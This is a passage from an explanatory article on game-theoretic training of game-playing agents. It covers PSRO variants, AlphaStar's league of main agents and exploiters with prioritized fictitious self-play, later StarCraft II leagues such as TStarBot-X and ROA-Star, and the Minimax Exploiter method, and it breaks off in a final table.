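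Ignoring weaknesses can also keep the algorithm from finding a move that beats every move in a cycle. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beats each of the other three by 0.4 points. The policy that starts as rock trains against rock and scissors in equal parts. Rock averages 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth move only 0.4, so the policy stays with rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the algorithm stops at a third each, with an exploitability of 0.4. An ordinary best response to that final mixture would have found the fourth move, because the other three moves average zero against it.

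Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, found a more general problem. Earlier diversity methods try to enlarge the "gamescape", the range of payoffs that a population can produce against the opponents found so far. Yao and colleagues proved that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a less exploitable population. The four-move game with the well shows both halves of this. Suppose the only known opponent throws rock:

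- A player who has paper gains nothing in payoff range by adding the well, since both beat rock by one point. But paper alone loses a full point to scissors, while two thirds paper and one third well never loses more than 1/3 on average.
- A policy that forfeits every game widens the range from {1} to everything between −1 and 1, and is useless.

Their alternative compares the policies themselves. It takes every mixture of the existing policies, a set called the policy hull, and rewards a new policy for its distance from the nearest point in that set:

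new policy = the π that maximizes u(π, σ) + λ × (distance from π to the hull)

Here u(π, σ) is π's payoff against the opponent's mixture σ, and λ sets the weight of the bonus for differing from old policies. A policy that only recombines old ones gets no bonus. To compute the distance, the method represents a policy by the probability that it plays each sequence of its own actions, and it estimates the distance from sampled play.

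Yao and colleagues judge a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies could have. They proved that enlarging the hull never raises this number. But adding any policy, even the one that forfeits, never raises it either. The theorem therefore shows that following the bonus won't make the population more exploitable by this measure, but it doesn't show that the bonus leads to the most useful policy. Experiments are needed to determine whether it helps in practice.

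### Choosing a mixture with unknown opponents in mind

Anytime PSRO is the learned version of anytime double oracle. It replaces the unrestricted opponent with a single opponent that learns. Each round starts with a mixture that gives every policy in the population equal weight. The opponent trains against this mixture for a few steps, then the mixture shifts toward the policies that do best against the opponent, and these two updates alternate until the round ends. The opponent then joins the population. This procedure needs no payoff table.

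The gain can be large even when the population stays the same. In the four-move game with the well, consider a player who has only rock, paper and scissors:

| Mixture of rock, paper, scissors | Most an opponent can win | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | Well |
| 3/9, 4/9, 2/9 | 1/9 | Well, paper or scissors |

Ordinary PSRO plays the first mixture. Anytime PSRO aims for the second, which is a third as exploitable because its extra paper guards against the well before anyone has added it. This only works if the learning opponent finds the well during the round. Otherwise, anytime PSRO also settles on playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each.

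The last column shows another problem. Against the safer mixture, paper and scissors earn an opponent exactly as much as the well, so a learner has no reason to prefer the well, the only move that would be new. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can get stuck at high exploitability unless it chooses a best response that the population lacks, and that such responses may be hard to learn. They suggest that rewarding diversity might help.

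If the best responses are exact and the mixtures are accurate to within ε, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε in a round. The learned version has no such guarantee, but its exploitability rarely rose in experiments. It did better than PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel. On Leduc poker, it was clearly better with small lookup tables and about equal, though steadier, with neural networks. The gap between the methods was largest in a game where players choose points on a hilly surface. PSRO needed roughly five million training games there to become as hard to exploit as the random policy it had started from.

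### Adding policies that are already mixed

Anytime PSRO still adds deterministic policies, and an equilibrium may need many of them. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a six-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which each move beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. Double oracle, starting from one move, has to collect five or six moves before it can play an equilibrium. A single policy that plays all six equally often would be enough.

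Finding the ideal mixed policy is as hard as solving the game, so Self-Play PSRO adds a rough approximation of it. In each round, an opponent trains against the player's mixture, as in anytime PSRO. At the same time, a new policy trains against that opponent, and the mixture, which includes the new policy, shifts toward whichever policies do well. The new policy keeps changing as the opponent adapts, so at the end of the round the method saves the policy's average over time, for the same reason that fictitious play uses an average. The method also adds the usual best response. The new policy learns from games the other policies already play, so training it takes more computation but no extra games.

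The test games were Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, small versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times. Exploitability fell much faster than with PSRO or anytime PSRO, often from the first round. Saving the policy's final version instead of its average removed part of the advantage.

The mixture is harder to tune while one of its members keeps changing, and Self-Play PSRO tends to level off later in training at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO. The researchers therefore switch to anytime PSRO after some rounds, but they have no principled rule for when to switch.

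### Testing an addition before keeping it

None of these methods checks whether an addition improved the population more than another would have. Global PSRO, from 2026, trains several candidates and compares them. Each round has two stages:

1. Exploration. The program takes the usual opponent mixture and several random ones. One neural network, which receives the mixture as an input, learns a response to each.
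2. Selection. For each candidate, the program estimates what the population exploitability would be with that candidate included. It does this as anytime PSRO does, by adjusting a mixture against a learning opponent. It then adds the best candidate and the opponent that trained against it.

The estimate can be too low by chance, so it needs one correction. If the improved mixture barely uses the new candidate, the candidate cannot have caused the improvement, so the program raises its score.

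The paper compares many versions of PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel with the same total number of game steps, counting the steps that Global PSRO spends on testing candidates. The figures are estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs:

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
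| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Policy space diversity, equilibrium mixture | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Policy space diversity, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| Policy space diversity, projected replicator dynamics | 0.739 | 0.562 | 0.309 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The diversity bonus slowed early learning with all three meta-solvers. By the end, it had helped with equal weights and projected replicator dynamics, but not with the equilibrium mixture. Anytime PSRO's early lead over ordinary PSRO had disappeared by the end. Projected replicator dynamics, the most successful meta-solver in the 2017 poker experiments, came last here.

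Small differences in this table mean little. Population exploitability cannot rise as a population grows, yet the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million, so the measurement error must be at least a few hundredths. Global PSRO's lead at the end is larger than that. An exact calculation would take too much computation for this game, so the estimates come from a learned opponent and miss any weakness it failed to find. They also assume the best mixture available from the population, which the meta-solver may not select.

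Most of the benefit comes from the selection stage. Choosing among the candidates at random, or training only the usual one, worsened results more than any other change. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only modestly in the smaller games where the researchers tried it. Global PSRO also did better than the other methods on Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Ordinary PSRO with the equilibrium mixture did slightly better on Kuhn poker, probably because that game is so small that the restricted game soon resembles the full one.

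### Best responses written as programs

A learner that explores at random may never throw the well, even though anyone who reads the rules knows that it exists. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write each best response as a program. The model receives the rules of the game and either the source code or a description of the opponents in the current mixture. The rest of the loop is the same as in PSRO. The researchers tried accepting the first program, letting the model revise a losing program up to ten times, and using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score well.

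The experiments ran for 20 rounds on two games: rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match and Leduc poker with 100 hands per match. For rock-paper-scissors, the evaluation opponents were 43 programs from old competitions; for poker, they were a near-equilibrium player and two simple players.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average result | Worst loss | Leduc poker: average result | Worst loss |
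|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Up to ten revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| First program | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

In both games, more effort searching for a best response reduced the worst loss. Information about the opponents mattered even more. When the model wrote rock-paper-scissors programs without that information, the average result was still good at 135.3, but the worst loss rose to 614.2.

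The comparison with neural networks is less impressive than it looks. Random throws break even on average against each of the 43 programs, and the neural version of PSRO did much worse than that. Its learner had evidently failed, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

Hennes and colleagues call a program's worst loss its "within population exploitability", but this covers only the opponents on their list, so the program's true exploitability could be far higher. In poker, the worst result always came against the near-equilibrium player, which does not adapt to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program chooses its throws by a fixed rule, an opponent who runs a copy of it can predict and beat all 1,000 throws, even if no program on the list wins by more than 25.

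## How did AlphaStar's league use exploiter agents?

PSRO trains every new policy to beat the current mixture of opponents. For AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, DeepMind gave agents different tasks. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes simultaneously training three main agents to beat every opponent and nine exploiters to look for weaknesses.

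In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act in real time and see only what is near their own units. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. A game takes about ten minutes, and an agent has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, so random exploration would miss most strategies.

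### Starting from human games

Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the exploration problem with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Flying units might work better, but to discover this the agent would have to construct the right buildings, produce the units and control them well over thousands of steps. Clumsy attempts lose games, so training discourages them, as with the well in four-move rock-paper-scissors.

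The researchers therefore started with imitation. For each race, they trained a neural network to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting policies ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning. Every agent in the league began as a copy of one of them.

Reinforcement learning could still have erased most of what the agents had learned from people. To prevent this, the researchers penalized an agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the human-imitating policy. They also gave the main agents summaries of strategies from human games. Each summary listed the first 20 units and buildings the player had made, along with everything else the player had made. In some training games, a main agent earned extra reward for following its summary. This kept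 a wide range of human openings in use, so the agents kept practising against them. In the rated games against people, the agents got no summary and chose their own strategies.

### Who plays whom

The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. From time to time, the training program froze a copy of a learning agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. It created almost 900 of these saved players in 44 days. The three types of agent followed different rules:

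| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and saved players of all types | Main agents, current or saved | Saved players of all types |
| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
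| Returns to the human-imitating policy | Never | After every save | With 25% probability after a save |

A main agent plays 35% of its games in self-play against the current main agents of all three races. Another 50% are against saved players chosen by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which favours the opponents the agent has most trouble with. The remaining 15% guard against forgetting and known exploits by matching the agent with earlier main agents it can no longer beat and with past main exploiters. If there are no such opponents, the agent uses these games for self-play.

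A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents. At first it usually can't, because it starts as an imitation of a good amateur and faces a much stronger player. An agent that loses every game can't tell which of its actions were better than others. So when its chance of winning is below 20%, the main exploiter spends half its time playing saved versions of the main agents, mostly ones close to its own level. It returns to the current versions as it improves.

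A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no saved player can beat. The strategy may itself be easy to beat, and no main exploiter trains against the league exploiters to exploit that weakness. A successful league exploiter has found a weakness in the whole league, whereas a main exploiter may find one that only the current main agents have.

An exploiter that reaches its training time limit joins the league even if it has found no weakness. The main agents then rarely play it, because the matchmaking rule gives few games to opponents they already beat.

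PSRO chooses training opponents by solving a restricted game. In the league, each agent instead has its own mixture of opponents, which changes with the agent's results. The main agents also keep learning throughout, while PSRO trains a new policy in each round.

### How PFSP picks an opponent

DeepMind found that fictitious play, with its equal weighting of past opponents, was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. It wastes many games on opponents that the agent beats almost every time. PFSP instead draws saved player B as an opponent for agent A with probability

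P(B) = f(A's win rate against B) / (sum of f over all candidate opponents)

The function f determines which opponents get priority. If x is the agent's win rate against a given opponent, the default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents that the agent beats about half the time. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the alternative.

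Suppose there are three candidates, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. These add up to 1.4, so the hardest opponent gets 0.8/1.4, or 57% of the games. The other rules divide the games as follows:

| Weighting | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in fictitious play | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^p, p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
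| (1 − x)^p, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The difference matters more in a large league. For example, an agent might win 95% of its games against 99 saved players but only 10% against one exploiter. Under equal weighting, the exploiter appears in 1% of games, and a complete repair would raise the agent's average win rate only from 94.15% to 95%, so the weakness could easily persist. Under PFSP, the exploiter appears in 15% of games with p = 1 and in 77% with p = 2. Once the agent wins 95% of its games against the exploiter too, the exploiter's share of games falls back to 1%, and it rises again if the agent forgets the defence.

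Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation of training for the worst case instead of the average. They don't prove that it leads to an equilibrium, and the worst case means only the worst among saved players.

### Why exploiters start over

Once a main exploiter has found a winning strategy, further training would mostly refine that strategy. A copy of the exploiter stays in the league, so the main agents will learn to counter the strategy anyway. Resetting the exploiter to the human-imitating policy discards behavior that was useful only for the old strategy. The exploiter can then search again from a broad range of human strategies and may settle on a different one.

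If the researchers had reset the exploiters to random play, each would have had to learn StarCraft from scratch before it could threaten a main agent. Human data helps the exploiters reach strategies that take thousands of correct steps, much as the recorded games in Lanier and colleagues' experiment took agents to positions they could not reach alone. It also biases the search, because an exploiter that begins with human openings and is penalized for moving away from human play is more likely to find a variation on something people do than a strategy no one has tried.

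The records of which units the Protoss agents built fit this account. The exploiters moved quickly between combinations of units, while the main agents changed more slowly. But no published comparison removes only the resets, so their separate contribution is unknown.

### What each part added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the system's parts in a simplified setting, with one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss), and a limit of 10 billion training steps. Unless they were testing a different arrangement, they trained only main agents, with half the games in self-play and half against opponents chosen by PFSP.

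The AlphaStar researchers measured strength as an Elo rating from games against 57 test agents: 17 that played particular human strategies, and the first 20 main agents and 20 league exploiters from a full league. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "elite" opponent is rated 603.

| League | Test Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
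| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating by 284 points. A lead of that size means winning about 67% of games under the paper's rating formula, or about 76% under the approximation it gives for that formula.

Relative population performance compares two leagues as wholes. Suppose each league can send any of its agents to a match, with probabilities of its choosing. The measure is the first league's expected win rate when both choose their probabilities at equilibrium:

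RPP = pᵀWq

Here W holds the win rate of every agent in the first league against every agent in the second, and p and q are the two equilibrium mixtures. For example, suppose league A contains rock and paper, league B contains rock and scissors, and a draw counts as half a win. At equilibrium, each league plays rock two thirds of the time and its other move one third, which gives A a relative population performance of 67%.

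Vinyals and colleagues present this as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only the strategies in the opposing league. In the example, an outsider who always throws paper would score 83% against A's mixture, but the comparison doesn't show this weakness because league B has no paper. Vinyals and colleagues also do not name the opposing league used for the 6%, 35% and 62% figures, so the order of these figures is more informative than their exact values.

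There are two other reasons for caution. More than a third of the test agents were league exploiters, so a league that trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents. Adding exploiters also adds learning agents, and it is unclear whether the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent or to the whole league. If it applied to each agent, some of the gain might have come from extra computation. Even so, a rise from 6% to 62% is large, and adding main exploiters raised both measures even without league exploiters.

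A separate comparison without exploiters tested ways of choosing opponents. To measure forgetting, the researchers took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged that minimum over the training run.

| Training opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
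| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play was only 21 Elo points weaker than the mixture, but on average it won less than half its games against the earlier version that was hardest for it to beat. The Elo ratings barely reflected this weakness. Fictitious self-play and PFSP remained good at beating earlier versions but learned slowly, probably because they played only old opponents. The half-and-half mixture combined the speed of self-play with the other two methods' better results against earlier versions. In a more detailed analysis, PFSP was also less exploitable than fictitious self-play, though this was again measured only against the agents in the experiment.

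Human data made a bigger difference than exploiters:

| Use of human games | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| Same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| Same, with strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent ended up well below the built-in "very easy" opponent, which has a rating of 418. Starting from imitation of human games was not enough on its own, since reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. The penalty added another 380, more than both types of exploiter together. DeepMind attributes this to some strategies being easier to improve than others. An agent concentrates on the easy ones, the rest look increasingly weak because it no longer practises them, and it eventually abandons them. Human data had already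 prevented much of this in the league where the exploiters worked, so these results do not show how much exploiters would help an agent trained without human data.

### What happened in the full league

In the full 44-day run, the main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races while the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents grew more robust. That is plausible, but the main exploiters may instead have had too little training to become competent enough to exploit the remaining weaknesses. Each was repeatedly reset to the same imitation policy and trained for at most 4 billion steps between resets, so as the main agents improved, it had more to learn within the same limit.

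The researchers looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, counting three players as a cycle if each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. The larger number of exploiters explains only a small part of this gap. The saving rules imply that main agents made up at most about 29% of the saved players, so roughly 2% of all possible trios contained only main agents. If cycles had been equally common across all trios, around 70,000 would have involved only main agents.

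These counts match the design. Exploiters were specialists that beat some players and lost to others, while a newer main agent usually beat older main agents. The league's equilibrium mixture also put most of its weight on recent players. One main agent entered the mixture when it was saved on day 20 but had dropped out five days later because newer agents had overtaken it. This is evidence that the main agents weren't forgetting how to beat earlier players, but it comes only from games within the league.

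The 17 test agents with human strategies came from outside it. To make them, the researchers trained main agents without exploiters and assigned each one a strategy that they had picked by hand, such as attacking early with flying units or building cannons near the opponent's base. The league never trained against these agents. The share of them that the main agents beat in more than 80 of 160 games rose steadily during training. (The caption to the chart has this the wrong way round, but the axis label and the main text agree.)

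This is better evidence of robustness than games against familiar opponents. However, people already knew all the strategies, and the agents that used them had not trained against the finished main agents. An opponent that won 45% of its games would still have counted as beaten. Training an attacker against the frozen final agents would have been a more direct test, but the paper reports no such attacker.

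### Games against people

DeepMind tested the main agents on Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II. The service used its usual matchmaking to pair AlphaStar with players who had opted in, without telling them that their opponent was AlphaStar. The agents had a limited camera view and a cap on how fast they could act, and a professional player had approved both limits. After 27 days of league training, the agents ranked in the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days, they ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three races.

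| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The policies that only imitated people had an average rating of 3,699, so the league produced a very large gain in ordinary playing strength. But Vinyals and colleagues warn that these games "do not directly measure" AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The experiment was set up to prevent that kind of play, and a person usually has to recognize an opponent, study its habits and try different ideas against it in order to exploit it.

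Some players began to recognize AlphaStar despite its disguise. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and replays then showed actions that would be very hard for a person. Because players had identified AlphaStar after 50 games, the researchers ended the midpoint test at 60 games per race, while its rating was still rising. In the final test they spread the games over several accounts. This made sense for estimating normal strength, since opponents would otherwise have changed how they played, but it also means that the final ratings are weak evidence of how AlphaStar would perform against an opponent who knows what to expect.

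A short series of games can easily miss a weakness that few opponents exploit. If one player in a hundred used a strategy that always beat AlphaStar, there would be a 74% chance that none of 30 random opponents used it. Even over thousands of games, AlphaStar would lose only about 1% to that strategy, but a player who used it every time would always win.

### Players who found weaknesses

In December 2018, before DeepMind had built the league described above, an early AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. That version could see the whole map without moving a camera, and its league had no separate main and league exploiters. DeepMind also used a different agent in each game, drawn from the league's equilibrium mixture, so a weakness that a player noticed in one game might have been absent in the next.

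In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a new AlphaStar prototype that used the in-game camera. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), he scouted carefully and used a strong force of Immortals to defeat an army made up mostly of Stalkers. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, adds that MaNa harassed AlphaStar with small raids on its base and exploited its obvious failure to manage its units sensibly.

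Korzekwa considers three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa: the agent had trouble with the camera, it had trained too little, or the earlier agents had the same flaw and MaNa needed a few games to find it. He favours the first two. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Those agents had won 94% of their training games against the agents that played TLO, which had trained for about as long as the prototype. But DeepMind's internal rating for the prototype was above 7,000, higher than its estimate for either professional. If that rating was roughly right, the loss shows that an agent's average result against league opponents can be a poor guide to how it will handle one unfamiliar plan.

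Korzekwa describes more examples from replays of the Battle.net games in summer 2019. Accounts that players believed to be AlphaStar blocked themselves into their own bases, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to chase a well-placed enemy, or kept using failing tactics. Strong human players almost never do these things. But players were guessing which accounts were AlphaStar, and the replays predate the final test. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which AlphaStar trapped its new units behind its own factories, destroyed one factory to free them, and then started rebuilding it before they could leave. A reader of the post traced that game to the midpoint agent.

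The post also argues that gaps in the league led to gaps in the main agents. Its Zerg agents relied on early attacks and never learned to play long games well, so the Terran and Protoss agents had no strong late-game Zerg to practise against. A limitation shared by all the exploiters would create a blind spot in the same way. In the final Battle.net games, the Protoss and Terran agents together won 20 of 27 games (74%) against Zerg players and 23 of 33 (70%) against the other races. These results do not show the predicted weakness, but they do not refute it either, because there were so few games and there is no record here of how many went late.

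The closest thing to a test of repeated play took place at BlizzCon, a fan convention, on November 1 and 2, 2019. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* reported that visitors could play AlphaStar knowing what it was. In comments under the LessWrong post, viewers describe two series. Serral, a Zerg player and the 2018 world champion, lost 4–1. In the game he won, AlphaStar's Terran agent kept producing units suited to stopping an early attack, even as his late-game army destroyed them. A streamer at the same event won 7–3 and, according to one viewer, had largely figured AlphaStar out by the end. These are informal accounts of a few games, but they fit the view of Dave Churchill, a researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, who told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program yet but still vulnerable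 to strategies it had not seen.

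## How did later leagues change their exploiters?

Each time AlphaStar's exploiters restarted from the human-imitating policy, they needed a great deal of computing to catch up with the main agents. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried the same design with far less computing in *TStarBot-X*. Their league generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 of its speed. It had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg on a single map.

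The agents kept getting stronger, but the league lost its variety. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league produced only a few kinds of unit.

Han and colleagues attribute much of the problem to restarting the exploiters. At their training speed, an exploiter needed more than ten days to complete as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters took between resets, so new opponents would have joined the league very rarely. When they shortened the training period, the exploiters were too weak to threaten the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. Their imitation policy was also a worse starting point than AlphaStar's, and a league with only one race has fewer strategies to discover.

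### Continuing from a partly successful exploiter

The researchers' first remedy was to vary the exploiters' starting points. They made six versions of the imitation policy by training it further, each time on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. An exploiter that starts from one of these versions has a much smaller space to search.

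The second remedy was to restart exploiters less often. When an exploiter's training period ends, the program checks how often its saved versions beat the current main agent. If any of the latest versions win between 20% and 50% of games, the exploiter continues from the one closest to 50%. Otherwise it returns to its imitation policy. In trials, a simpler rule of always continuing from the most successful version led several strong exploiters with similar strategies to join the league in quick succession, which disrupted the main agent's training.

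Two other changes had less to do with exploiters. The main agent learned some basic responses from hand-written rules, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy flyers. Later, a penalty kept each agent's opening play close to how it had played about 12 hours earlier.

In week-long tests, Han and colleagues used relative population performance to compare each arrangement with their copy of AlphaStar's league. The new exploiters barely improved the league as a whole but made its main agents clearly stronger. Extra computing can't explain this, because both leagues used the same number of processors for their exploiters, divided among eight in the new league and four in the copy. The penalty improved performance greatly, and the rules only a little.

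The week-long tests, however, provide little evidence about the rule for continuing, because the main agent was still weak. Exploiters often beat it more than half the time and went back to their starting policies, much as AlphaStar's did. The full 57-day run provides better evidence. The exploiters stayed competitive throughout, and on the last day the main agent won most of its games against nearly every saved agent except a few of the newest exploiters.

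The agents from this run won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players. But in 24 of those games, the human was a Protoss or Terran specialist playing Zerg. Nobody played more than 13 games, which left little time to search for a weakness.

### Giving each exploiter a goal

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues, another Tencent team, introduced ROA-Star in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They had built their own copy of AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that an exploiter facing a strong opponent cannot search the whole range of strategies and needs guidance.

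AlphaStar gave its main agents summaries of strategies from human games but gave its exploiters none. ROA-Star gives most exploiters a summary too, chosen from a set of 193, and each exploiter keeps the same one until its next reset. There are two kinds of exploiter with goals:

| | Exploitative | Explorative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resets | 30% | 50% |
| Goal | One of the 10% of summaries with which the main agent wins most | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |
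| Starts as | A copy of the current main agent | The imitation policy |
| Looks for | Poor handling of details within a strong strategy | Strategies the main agent hardly knows |

The remaining 20% of resets produce an ordinary exploiter with no goal.

An agent has difficulty learning an unusual strategy even with a summary of it. AlphaStar's reward compared everything an agent had built with the target list, so an agent could score well by building the common items and skipping the crucial ones. An explorative exploiter instead earns reward for each correct item until its first mistake, and another training signal raises the probability of the item it should have built at that point. This would help with a move like the well in rock-paper-scissors, because the agent would learn from getting part of the gesture right.

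Huang and colleagues tested both rewards on six unusual strategies. With AlphaStar's reward, exploiters that had built everything else on the list correctly never built the last item. With the new reward, they built it 50% to 80% of the time.

### Working out what the opponent is doing

ROA-Star's other change applies to every agent. A separate network, trained on human games, estimates the opponent's hidden units, research and key buildings from what the agent can see, and the agent receives this estimate as it plays. The agent also earns a reward when the estimate becomes more accurate over a 30-second period, which encourages it to scout.

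In tests against four opponents with fixed strategies, this change raised the main agent's win rate from 22% to 52% against an army of Stalkers and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three.

They also trained five versions of the league for five days each with the same computing resources. They then found each main agent's lowest win rate against the other main agents in the experiment:

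| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With random goals for most exploiters | 12% |
| With chosen goals | 21% |
| With opponent modelling only | 19% |
| With chosen goals and opponent modelling | 50% |

Giving exploiters random goals doubled the lowest win rate, and choosing the goals deliberately raised it further. The two changes together improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains, probably because a main agent can use a counter-strategy it learned from an exploiter only if it recognizes its opponent's strategy in time.

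After ten days of training, ROA-Star's main agent had an average win rate of 84% against all the saved agents from both leagues, while the AlphaStar copy's main agent averaged 70%. Their lowest win rates were 44% and 1%. Ten days at this training speed is about 9.5 billion steps, or 5% of what AlphaStar's main agents received. The result shows that goals help a small league, but they may have helped AlphaStar's original league less.

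These worst cases also include only agents from the two leagues. In the fighting game benchmark FightLadder, a newly trained attacker won about 94% of its games against a league-trained agent, according to *Reinforcement Learning*.

### Sixty games against professionals

ROA-Star trained for 50 days and then played 20 games against each of three professionals, who ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players. This was a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous online games. The players knew they were playing an AI, could study replays between games, and had a week's break halfway through. The researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses, and two of the three chose a payment scheme that tripled their fee for a win.

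| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star led all three players early, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating it. That fits these games, but Jieshi and MacSed came from behind to tie, so each must have won more than half of the later games, and a longer series might have gone against ROA-Star. It also won three of five games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player. The AlphaStar copy did not play any of these people, so the games don't show how much the new exploiters contributed.

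### Using the main agent's own judgement

The StarCraft leagues used human games to give exploiters a competent start. A game studio may have no recorded human games, and its game may change every day during development. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for a way to speed up the training of an exploiter that starts from random play.

Their method uses the main agent's value estimates, its predictions of how much it will win from each position. The game is zero-sum, so a position that is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. After each move, the exploiter receives

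reward = R − αγ(1 − d) × max Q(s′, a)

R is the game's ordinary reward, and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of what it will win by taking action a in the new situation s′. The maximum is over the main agent's possible actions. The number d is 1 if the game has ended and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and α sets the strength of the hint.

Suppose a win is worth 10 points and α is 0.01. If the exploiter makes a move after which the main agent expects to win 6 points, the exploiter immediately loses about 0.06. If the main agent expects to lose 4 points instead, the exploiter gains about 0.04. The exploiter can therefore learn which move was better even if it loses both games. In practice, the researchers shift the extra reward so it is never positive. Otherwise, an exploiter might keep collecting it by repeating the same moves instead of finishing the game.

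The drawback is that the extra reward discourages the exploiter from reaching blind spots where the main agent evaluates a losing position as winning. A small α limits this problem because the result of the game still counts for much more than the extra reward. In Connect 4, an exploiter that relied entirely on an opponent's imperfect evaluation lost most of its games, while one that gave the evaluation a small weight learned faster than an ordinary exploiter.

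Bairamian and colleagues tested the method on four games:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Learned faster than with a reward only for the final result |
| Connect 4 | Learned faster than with a reward only for the final result |
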